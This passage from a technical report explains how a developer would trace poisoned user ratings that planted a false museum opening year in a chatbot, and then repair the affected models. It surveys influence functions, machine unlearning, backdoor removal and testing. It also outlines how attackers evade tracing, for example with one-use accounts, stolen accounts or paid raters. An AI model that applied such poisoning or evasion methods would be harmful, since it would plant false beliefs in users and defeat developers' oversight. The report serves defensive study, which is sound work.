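Preference tuning might give less clear results. In their standard form, the image attacks with visible triggers poisoned 10% of the training data, compared with 1.8% from the 14 accounts in B2. The image classifiers also choose from a fixed list of labels, while a chatbot can phrase the wrong year in many ways. For a reward model, the closest equivalent to "equally likely" would be giving both answers the same score, but Shan and colleagues did not test this.

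If applied to ratings, the method would probably also cluster honest mistakes with poisoned ratings, since both change the model in the same way.

Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag", in which an attacker crafts a mistake so that the search points to an innocent supplier. They say investigators need reliable provenance records and confirmation by a person before holding anyone responsible. Even without a false flag, a method that is right 98.4% of the time would wrongly implicate about 14 ratings in a list of 900.

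More recent research traces attacks to participants instead of single examples. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLForensics, a method for systems in which many devices train a shared model without sharing their data. It looks for the malicious devices, much as the museum investigation looks for accounts. But each device sends the developer its own model updates, whereas a chatbot user contributes only ratings, so the method would need substantial changes to work on feedback.

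### Estimating the influence of each rating

*Influence functions* estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They are a form of *data attribution*, which assigns responsibility for a model's behaviour to items in its training data. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to reward models. A different team tested vote rigging on Chatbot Arena.

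The developer first needs a small set of trusted comparisons. For the museum, it could consist of pairs of answers in which an expert prefers the one that gives 1962. The influence of rating $i$ on the reward model's errors in that set is

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the trusted comparisons and $\ell_i$ is the loss on rating $i$. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for a gradient, a list of how much a loss changes as each of the model's weights increases. The matrix $H$ adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If $I_i$ is positive, counting rating $i$ more heavily in training would make the reward model worse at the trusted comparisons.

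A model with only two weights makes this easier to follow. Ignore $H$ and let the gradient for the trusted comparisons be $(2, 0)$. A rating with gradient $(1, 1)$ gets a score of

$$-(2 \times 1 + 0 \times 1) = -2,$$

so it helps the model. A rating with gradient $(-1, 1)$ gets a score of 2 and harms it. The investigators would look first at the ratings with the highest scores.

For a large reward model, $H$ is impossible to compute directly. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million weights, so $H$ would have around 1.8 quadrillion entries. They instead use an approximation that needs only the gradients, and compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 ratings, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for an earlier method without compression.

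Most of the computation goes into compressing the gradients of the training data. A developer can store and reuse the compressed gradients, so investigating a second claim takes little additional computation. If the time grows in proportion to the number of ratings, preparing B2 would take five or six hours.

The researchers tested the method on a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, which they trained on 15,000 ratings from a public Anthropic dataset. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour flattering answers in another. A randomly chosen reversed rating got a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time in the length experiment and 71% of the time in the flattery experiment. Guessing would give 50%, and other statistical detectors reached about 60%.

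An 80% success rate in such comparisons still leaves a lot of work in a large batch. If the method did equally well on the 900 suspect ratings in B2, and all of them were poisoned, the average poisoned rating would rank below about 9,800 honest ones:

$$0.2 \times 49{,}100 = 9{,}820.$$

Some poisoned ratings would rank much higher, so the top of the list could still provide useful leads.

Min and colleagues also examined ratings they hadn't altered. They asked people to review the 100 that seemed most harmful by their measure for length bias. The reviewers found that 47 had the wrong label, 38 were correct and 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100, 13 were wrong. The method found errors at more than three times the rate of random sampling, but a developer who blamed everyone whose rating it selected would have blamed many people for reasonable judgements.

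The trusted comparisons have to resemble the training data. Fifty were enough to detect the biases, but performance on length bias fell from 80% to 62% when the comparisons came from another dataset. For the museum, an expert could spend half an afternoon writing 50 comparisons that resemble ordinary chatbot conversations.

Influence scores add little for ratings that a text search can already find. They would mainly be useful for finding ratings that support 1926 but that a search would miss, such as those that refer to the museum by a nickname or in another language. They could also show which of the 360 other ratings from the 14 accounts contributed to the error.

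Influence functions performed poorly in Shan and colleagues' own comparison. Less than 69% of the images the functions identified were poisoned, and on a set of 1.3 million images the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. They think the method works poorly because poisoning is a group effect, in which each example contributes too little to stand out. Min and colleagues' later method is much faster but does not remove this difficulty, and they tested it on labelling biases, not on a coordinated attack on one fact.

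They also warn that the approximation may become less accurate as models grow. For now, influence scores are best for choosing which ratings to remove in a retraining test, which can then show whether those ratings caused the error.

### When tracing fails

The search by account fails if the attacker uses each account only once. If the 540 ratings had come from 540 accounts, looking up each account's other activity would reveal almost nothing. Retraining without all 620 ratings would probably still remove the error, but the investigators couldn't separate the attacker's ratings from the honest ones. They could look for accounts that signed up in the same hour or used the same device, if the developer recorded that information. They would find neither pattern if the attacker had paid strangers to submit one rating each.

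Stolen accounts lead investigators to the wrong people. An account that rated recipes for two years, then praised answers with the wrong opening year for the museum 40 times in one night, was probably stolen. Removing all its ratings would throw away two years of honest feedback, and banning it would punish the victim. Investigators can use the timestamps to remove only the ratings from that night and test whether that is enough to correct the answer.

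Honest users complicate the investigation more once M2 starts answering 1926, because visitors who trust the chatbot may give that answer a thumbs-up. If 700 of them do so while B3 is being collected, their ratings will outnumber all 300 from the suspect accounts, and removing the attacker's ratings might leave the error in M3. An investigator who examined only M3 and B3 would see mostly honest mistakes by ordinary users and might conclude that there had been no attack. By following the link from M3 back to M2 and B2, the investigator can see that the error began earlier, with 14 accounts.

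The search also depends on somebody noticing a false answer. Investigators need a question to ask the model in retraining tests, a known mistake for the clustering method, and comparisons on the right subject for influence functions. If the museum had never complained, nobody would have looked at the 14 accounts.

Once they have those accounts, the investigators can search for other damage by asking M2 about every subject in the 360 remaining ratings. They might discover that 50 of these ratings praised a previously unreported false statement about a local clinic. But if a different attacker had used other accounts to plant that statement, the museum investigation would not lead them to it.

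## Repairing the affected models

Once the investigators have traced the museum's wrong opening year to 14 accounts, the developer has to repair M2, M3 and everything built from them. The most reliable repair is to retrain the later versions from M1 without the ratings that caused the error. Other methods need less computation, but in experiments they have often left part of the damage in place.

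### Stopping the spread

The developer first stops training on ratings from the 14 accounts. It should keep these ratings in storage, because some repairs need them and a review may later clear some of them. It also has to hold off training on ratings that users have given since M3's release, because those users were rating answers from a poisoned model.

Meanwhile, M3 still gives the wrong year in 14% of its answers. As a stopgap, the developer can put the correct year in the system prompt or block answers that contain the wrong one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that such measures leave the model's weights unchanged. A filter for "1926" would also miss an answer that calls the museum a century old.

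### Returning to M1

The fastest way to replace the poisoned model is to put M1 back into service. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. M1 gave no wrong answers to 1,000 questions, though the developer should still check whether any of the 14 accounts contributed to B1.

Rolling back to M1 discards two updates, including whatever M2 learned from the 49,100 ratings in B2 that came from other accounts. If the update to M2 had also stopped the model from writing a certain kind of insecure code, the rollback would bring that fault back. A developer might reasonably keep M3 running with a stopgap if the error is a museum's opening year, but a wrong dose of a medicine would justify losing the updates.

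A rollback also improves the next batch of feedback, because users start rating M1's answers instead of M3's.

### Retraining M2 and M3 in turn

To recover the lost updates, the developer trains M1 on B2 again without the suspect ratings. The investigation already produced three such models, which gave the wrong year, 1926, in 4 answers per 1,000 on average. M1 never gave that year, so some of the 80 ratings of the claim from other accounts may also support it. An expert could read all 80 in an hour or two, and the developer could then retrain without those that favour 1926 to produce a model called M2-clean.

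M3-clean has to start from M2-clean, because the old M3 started from M2's weights. It also needs a cleaned version of B3. Removing the 300 ratings from the 14 accounts isn't enough to clean B3, because honest visitors may also have rewarded M2's wrong answers.

Suppose visitors who didn't know the year gave a thumbs-up to 1,000 of M2's answers about it. They liked both years equally, so 110 thumbs-ups went to 1926 and 890 to 1962, in proportion to how often M2 wrote each. The 890 might seem certain to win, but each thumbs-up pushes by one minus the probability of the rated answer, as in the earlier calculation. If M2-clean gives the wrong year with probability $p$, the total push towards the error is

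$$110(1-p) - 890p.$$

At $p = 0.004$, this is about 106, and it falls to zero only at $p = 0.11$. In this simplified two-answer model, B3 would lead M2-clean to make the mistake as often as M2 did, even without any ratings from the attacker. The real error rate might stay lower because KTO weakens the push as the model moves away from its starting point.

A separate reward model would make this less likely. It would learn that users liked both years equally and score them about the same, so reinforcement learning would do little to favour 1926. The error would still spread if users preferred the wrong answer, perhaps because M2 stated it more confidently.

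The developer therefore needs to remove every rating in B3 that rewards 1926, whoever gave it. It also needs to check the thumbs-downs on 1962, since some may be complaints about something else in the answer. It can keep the thumbs-downs on 1926 and the thumbs-ups for 1962.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) explains why removing the attacker's ratings isn't enough. In the paper's terms, *untraining* removes the influence of particular examples, while *unlearning* removes the behaviour those examples represent. In its illustration, a model untrained on two circles still classifies circles correctly because it learned from other circles in the data. The visitors' ratings in B3 could likewise preserve the behaviour in M3. Untraining and unlearning give the same result only if the developer's list includes every example that teaches the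 behaviour.

Nobody can make such a list for an undiscovered false claim. If the attacker also used B2 to plant a false statement about a local clinic, honest users may have rewarded that statement in B3 as well. Where ratings are cheap, it may be safer to discard B3 and collect a new batch on M2-clean's answers.

Retraining can fail to repair a model if the list of manipulated examples is incomplete. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments on image classifiers with 1% of the training data manipulated. Retraining without the 80% of manipulated examples that were known didn't remove the harm. In B2, 1% would be 500 ratings, so if the result carries over to ratings, missing 100 of them could be enough for the error to persist.

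### How many honest ratings to give up

A cautious developer would exclude all 980 ratings that the investigators set aside in B2. If the 360 on other subjects and the 80 from other accounts were all honest, the developer would lose 440 good ratings, or 0.9% of the batch.

A simple rule can help with doubtful ratings. Let $q$ be the chance that a rating is poisoned, $h$ the harm from leaving it in if it is, and $v$ the value lost by excluding it if it is honest. Excluding it is better on average if

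$$q\,h > (1-q)\,v, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{v}{v+h}.$$

If a poisoned rating does 20 times as much harm as an honest one does good, the developer should exclude any rating with more than about a 5% chance of being poisoned. This threshold is approximate because the harm from one poisoned rating depends on how many others remain in the data.

The loss can also fall heavily on a small group of users. If the 14 accounts wrote in Hungarian and the developer dropped every Hungarian rating from that month, the next model could get worse for all Hungarian speakers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that data which mislead a model on one prompt may help it on others. The developer can check for such losses by training one model with the 440 doubtful ratings and one without, then comparing their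 answers on the subjects those ratings cover.

The visitors who believed M2 should keep their accounts and lose only their influence on this one fact.

### What makes retraining affordable

Retraining is practical for the museum developer because M1 still exists and only the preference tuning has to be repeated. For a model of a given size, the compute needed for training grows roughly with the number of tokens processed. If M1's pretraining covered 2 trillion tokens and the 50,000 ratings in B2 average 1,000 tokens each, one pass over B2 covers 50 million tokens, or 1/40,000 of the pretraining.

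KTO needs some extra compute per token for the reference model, but this hardly changes the comparison. PPO can need far more compute because it also involves generating and scoring new answers. If a developer uses a lot of compute at this stage, each repair will also take a lot, even if every checkpoint was saved.

Without M1, the developer would have to return to an older checkpoint and repeat every batch since then. Storage is a weak reason for deleting old versions, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

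The number of later versions also affects the repair. On Cursor's fastest schedule, a product could go through 144 versions in 30 days. Repairing them one by one would take 144 training runs, and the users in each batch would have rated answers from a poisoned model. It would be simpler to return to the last clean checkpoint and train it once on all the cleaned batches, though older ratings fit the current model less well.

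### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* methods adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain examples. Many of them use *gradient ascent*, which runs training in reverse:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L$ is the loss on the poisoned examples, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Gradient ascent adds the last term to make the poisoned examples less probable, whereas ordinary training subtracts it to make them more probable.

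In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. The researchers poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned to judge film reviews. No method worked as well as retraining across the different attacks.

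In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, while retraining without them gave 89.2%. Further training on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%. Gradient ascent left the model no better than random guessing. But further training on clean data typically failed against attacks that targeted particular answers, which are closer to the museum case.

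Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they support with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also move it in directions that clean examples barely affect, so training on more clean data doesn't reverse the change. If this is right, a complete repair would have to use the poisoned examples, so the developer has a reason to keep the attacker's ratings.

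Later results also suggest that developers can't rely on ordinary updates to remove an error. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes attempts to clean a poisoned search component that finds documents for an AI system. After 5 to 30 passes of training on clean data, the secret trigger still lowered the component's score by 23 to 30 points, whether or not researchers had first removed 30% of the component's weights. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean data weakens a backdoor, but slowly and at a rate that depends on how the attacker mixed in the poison.

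In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report more positive results. They used gradient ascent to repair nine summarisation models after attacks that included changing a single name, date or number in the training summaries. They took at most 50 small steps, checked summary quality every ten, and went back to the previous checkpoint if quality fell below 95% of its original level. On average, the repair removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases and used a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, it succeeded in 78% to 82% of cases.

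These results are compatible with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, because Thota and Nilizadeh measured whether the bad behaviour had gone, not whether the model matched a retrained one. Their task was also easier in one respect, since a summarising model is given the correct date in the document, while a chatbot asked about the museum has to supply it from memory. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied widely across attacks and settings.

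Unlearning may have an advantage when the list of poisoned examples is incomplete. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated examples. The method weakens the weights that matter much more for the listed examples than for the rest of the data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues tried the original version on image classifiers, it failed to remove more subtle poison.

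Liu and colleagues repair systems with a reward model in two stages. They first use gradient ascent to make the reward model unlearn the misleading comparisons. They then train the chat model on the corrected scores, using only the prompts it had answered badly, with a penalty for changing its answers to other prompts. They don't apply gradient ascent to the chat model directly, because a comparison involves two answers and the chat model produces one. KTO doesn't have this problem, because each rating concerns a single answer.

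With one 1.3-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 compared two later versions with the model before reinforcement learning. It preferred the PPO-trained version 68% of the time and the repaired version 78.5% of the time. On the prompts that had gone wrong, GPT-4 preferred the repaired models to the unrepaired ones in 73% to 81% of comparisons. The advantage was smaller when the researchers included prompts that had gone well, so they think those answers may have got slightly worse. They tested general quality on ordinary public data, so it isn't known whether the method would remove one planted fact.

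Unlearning was developed to avoid the time and compute needed to train a whole model from scratch. The museum developer has to repeat only two rounds of preference tuning, so unlearning would save much less. For a small model that trains on a batch in an hour, a repair that takes a fifth of the time saves 48 minutes and may leave part of the error behind.

### Corrective training and direct edits

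The developer could also leave the old ratings' effects in M3 and train it on new examples that contradict those ratings. An expert might write 200 questions about the museum, each with one answer that gives 1962 and one that gives 1926, and the developer could run DPO on these pairs. As with DPO attacks, the model may learn to prefer the right answer without reliably writing it.

*CALIBURN* (2026) describes a variant, negative preference optimisation, that needs only the unwanted answer $y_l$. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is the DPO loss without the preferred answer:

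$$-\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

This makes 1926 less probable but doesn't train the model to give a particular year instead, so M3 could switch to 1936. Developers usually add ordinary examples to stop the model from losing other knowledge. In the museum case, these should include answers that give 1962.

An experiment on corrective training needs a control, because some of the improvement could come from training on any data. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) put secret triggers into ordinary text and kept the normal continuation, to teach the model that nothing special should follow a trigger. As a control, it also trained models on the same text without the triggers. The museum developer could likewise train one copy of M3 with the 200 corrections and another on ordinary ratings alone.

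Direct edits change a model's weights without another round of ordinary training. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) used such edits to remove backdoors that changed the sentiment of a model's answers. In each layer, the researchers estimated a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the backdoor, then altered the weights to remove that direction. Afterward, the backdoor still worked 5.5% of the time in a Gemma model and 2.5% in a Qwen model, with no loss of general ability. The result depended heavily on estimating the direction from the whole answer. When the researchers used only the end of the prompt, the start of the answer, or both, the backdoor still worked at least 78.5% of the time in Gemma.

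A backdoor that changes the tone of many answers may follow a single direction, but one wrong date is a narrower error. To correct it, the developer could use a knowledge-editing method to replace 1926 with 1962. Yoon and colleagues classify such edits as overwriting, because the influence of the original data may remain. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) proposes a way to look for that influence. The researchers train one prefix on a collection of edited facts so that, when placed before a question, it makes the edited model return its earlier answer. If such a prefix brought back 1926, the developer would know that the error was still in the model.

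### Rebuilding what came from M2

Next, the developer replaces the products derived from M2 or B2, starting with those that others depend on. The developer can easily remake M2-compact by quantising M2-clean, but has to retrain M2-phone on M2-clean's output. The other team can retrain R2 on the cleaned ratings, or try Liu and colleagues' method if retraining is too expensive.

Deleting the 31 bad examples from dataset D1 fixes the known error, but having M2-clean rewrite all 200,000 answers would probably also remove unnoticed false claims. The travel assistant T1 gave no wrong answers and can stay in service, as long as its next version is trained on the corrected dataset.

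### Testing the repair

The developer can't judge a repair only by repeating the questions that revealed the error. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rephrased questions, other languages, a little more fine-tuning or quantisation brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. M2-compact therefore needs its own test, even if the version it came from has passed.

The results for the museum might look like this:

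| Model | Wrong answers per 1,000, original wordings | Wrong answers per 1,000, new wordings | Prefers 1926 when offered both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, never exposed to B2 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| M3 | 140 | 135 | 88% |
| M3 after gradient ascent | 1 | 45 | 70% |
| M3-clean | 1 | 2 | 3% |

The other columns show that gradient ascent mainly taught the model to avoid answering "1926" to familiar questions. It would look as good as retraining if we tested only the original wordings.

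Developers should test models with both open questions and forced choices because neither consistently reveals more. Forced choices were far better at revealing false facts, but in the revised version of *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues report that their poisoned model wrote insecure code in 60% of open coding tasks, slightly more often than it chose such code in forced choices. GPT-4o graded the open answers and agreed with human judgement in every case the researchers reviewed, so a developer could grade thousands of answers this way and have people check a sample.

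Related questions can reveal an error that survives in another form. The developer could ask how old the museum is, when it will celebrate its centenary and whether it was open during the Second World War. The developer could also ask about other museums to check whether the repair made correct answers wrong.

Fewer wrong answers don't always mean a better repair. A model that refuses to discuss the museum never says 1926, but it is less useful than M1. Yoon and colleagues argue that a repaired model should be compared with one retrained without the data in question, including any mistakes the retrained model would make. In Hillel and colleagues' tests with false news, a repair that returned the model to its starting rate of 34% would have removed the whole effect of the attack.

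Standard privacy tests can also give false reassurance. They use a model's loss on an example to infer whether the model learned from it. Most of the unlearning methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues examined did well on such a test, but a more sensitive test still detected traces of the poison.

The developer has to repeat the checks after the next update. Users were rating M3's answers until the rollback, so any of those ratings that go into the next batch, B4, need the same review as B3. The attacker could also return with new accounts. Keeping the museum questions in the release tests will let the developer notice if M4 starts giving 1926 again.

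### Telling those affected

The developer should tell the museum when the correction is live and which products may still give the wrong year. Teams and customers who use M2-compact, M2-phone, R2 or D1 need the names of the affected versions and their replacements, because the developer may be unable to update copies that run on other people's machines.

The developer can use its records of which model answered which conversation to find users who received the wrong year for the museum's opening. Few of them would want a message about it, so a public note would be enough. If the false answer were about a medicine, the developer should contact them directly. A company that has cut the link between conversations and accounts would instead need to publish a warning with the false claim, the correct information and the dates when the chatbot gave the wrong answer.
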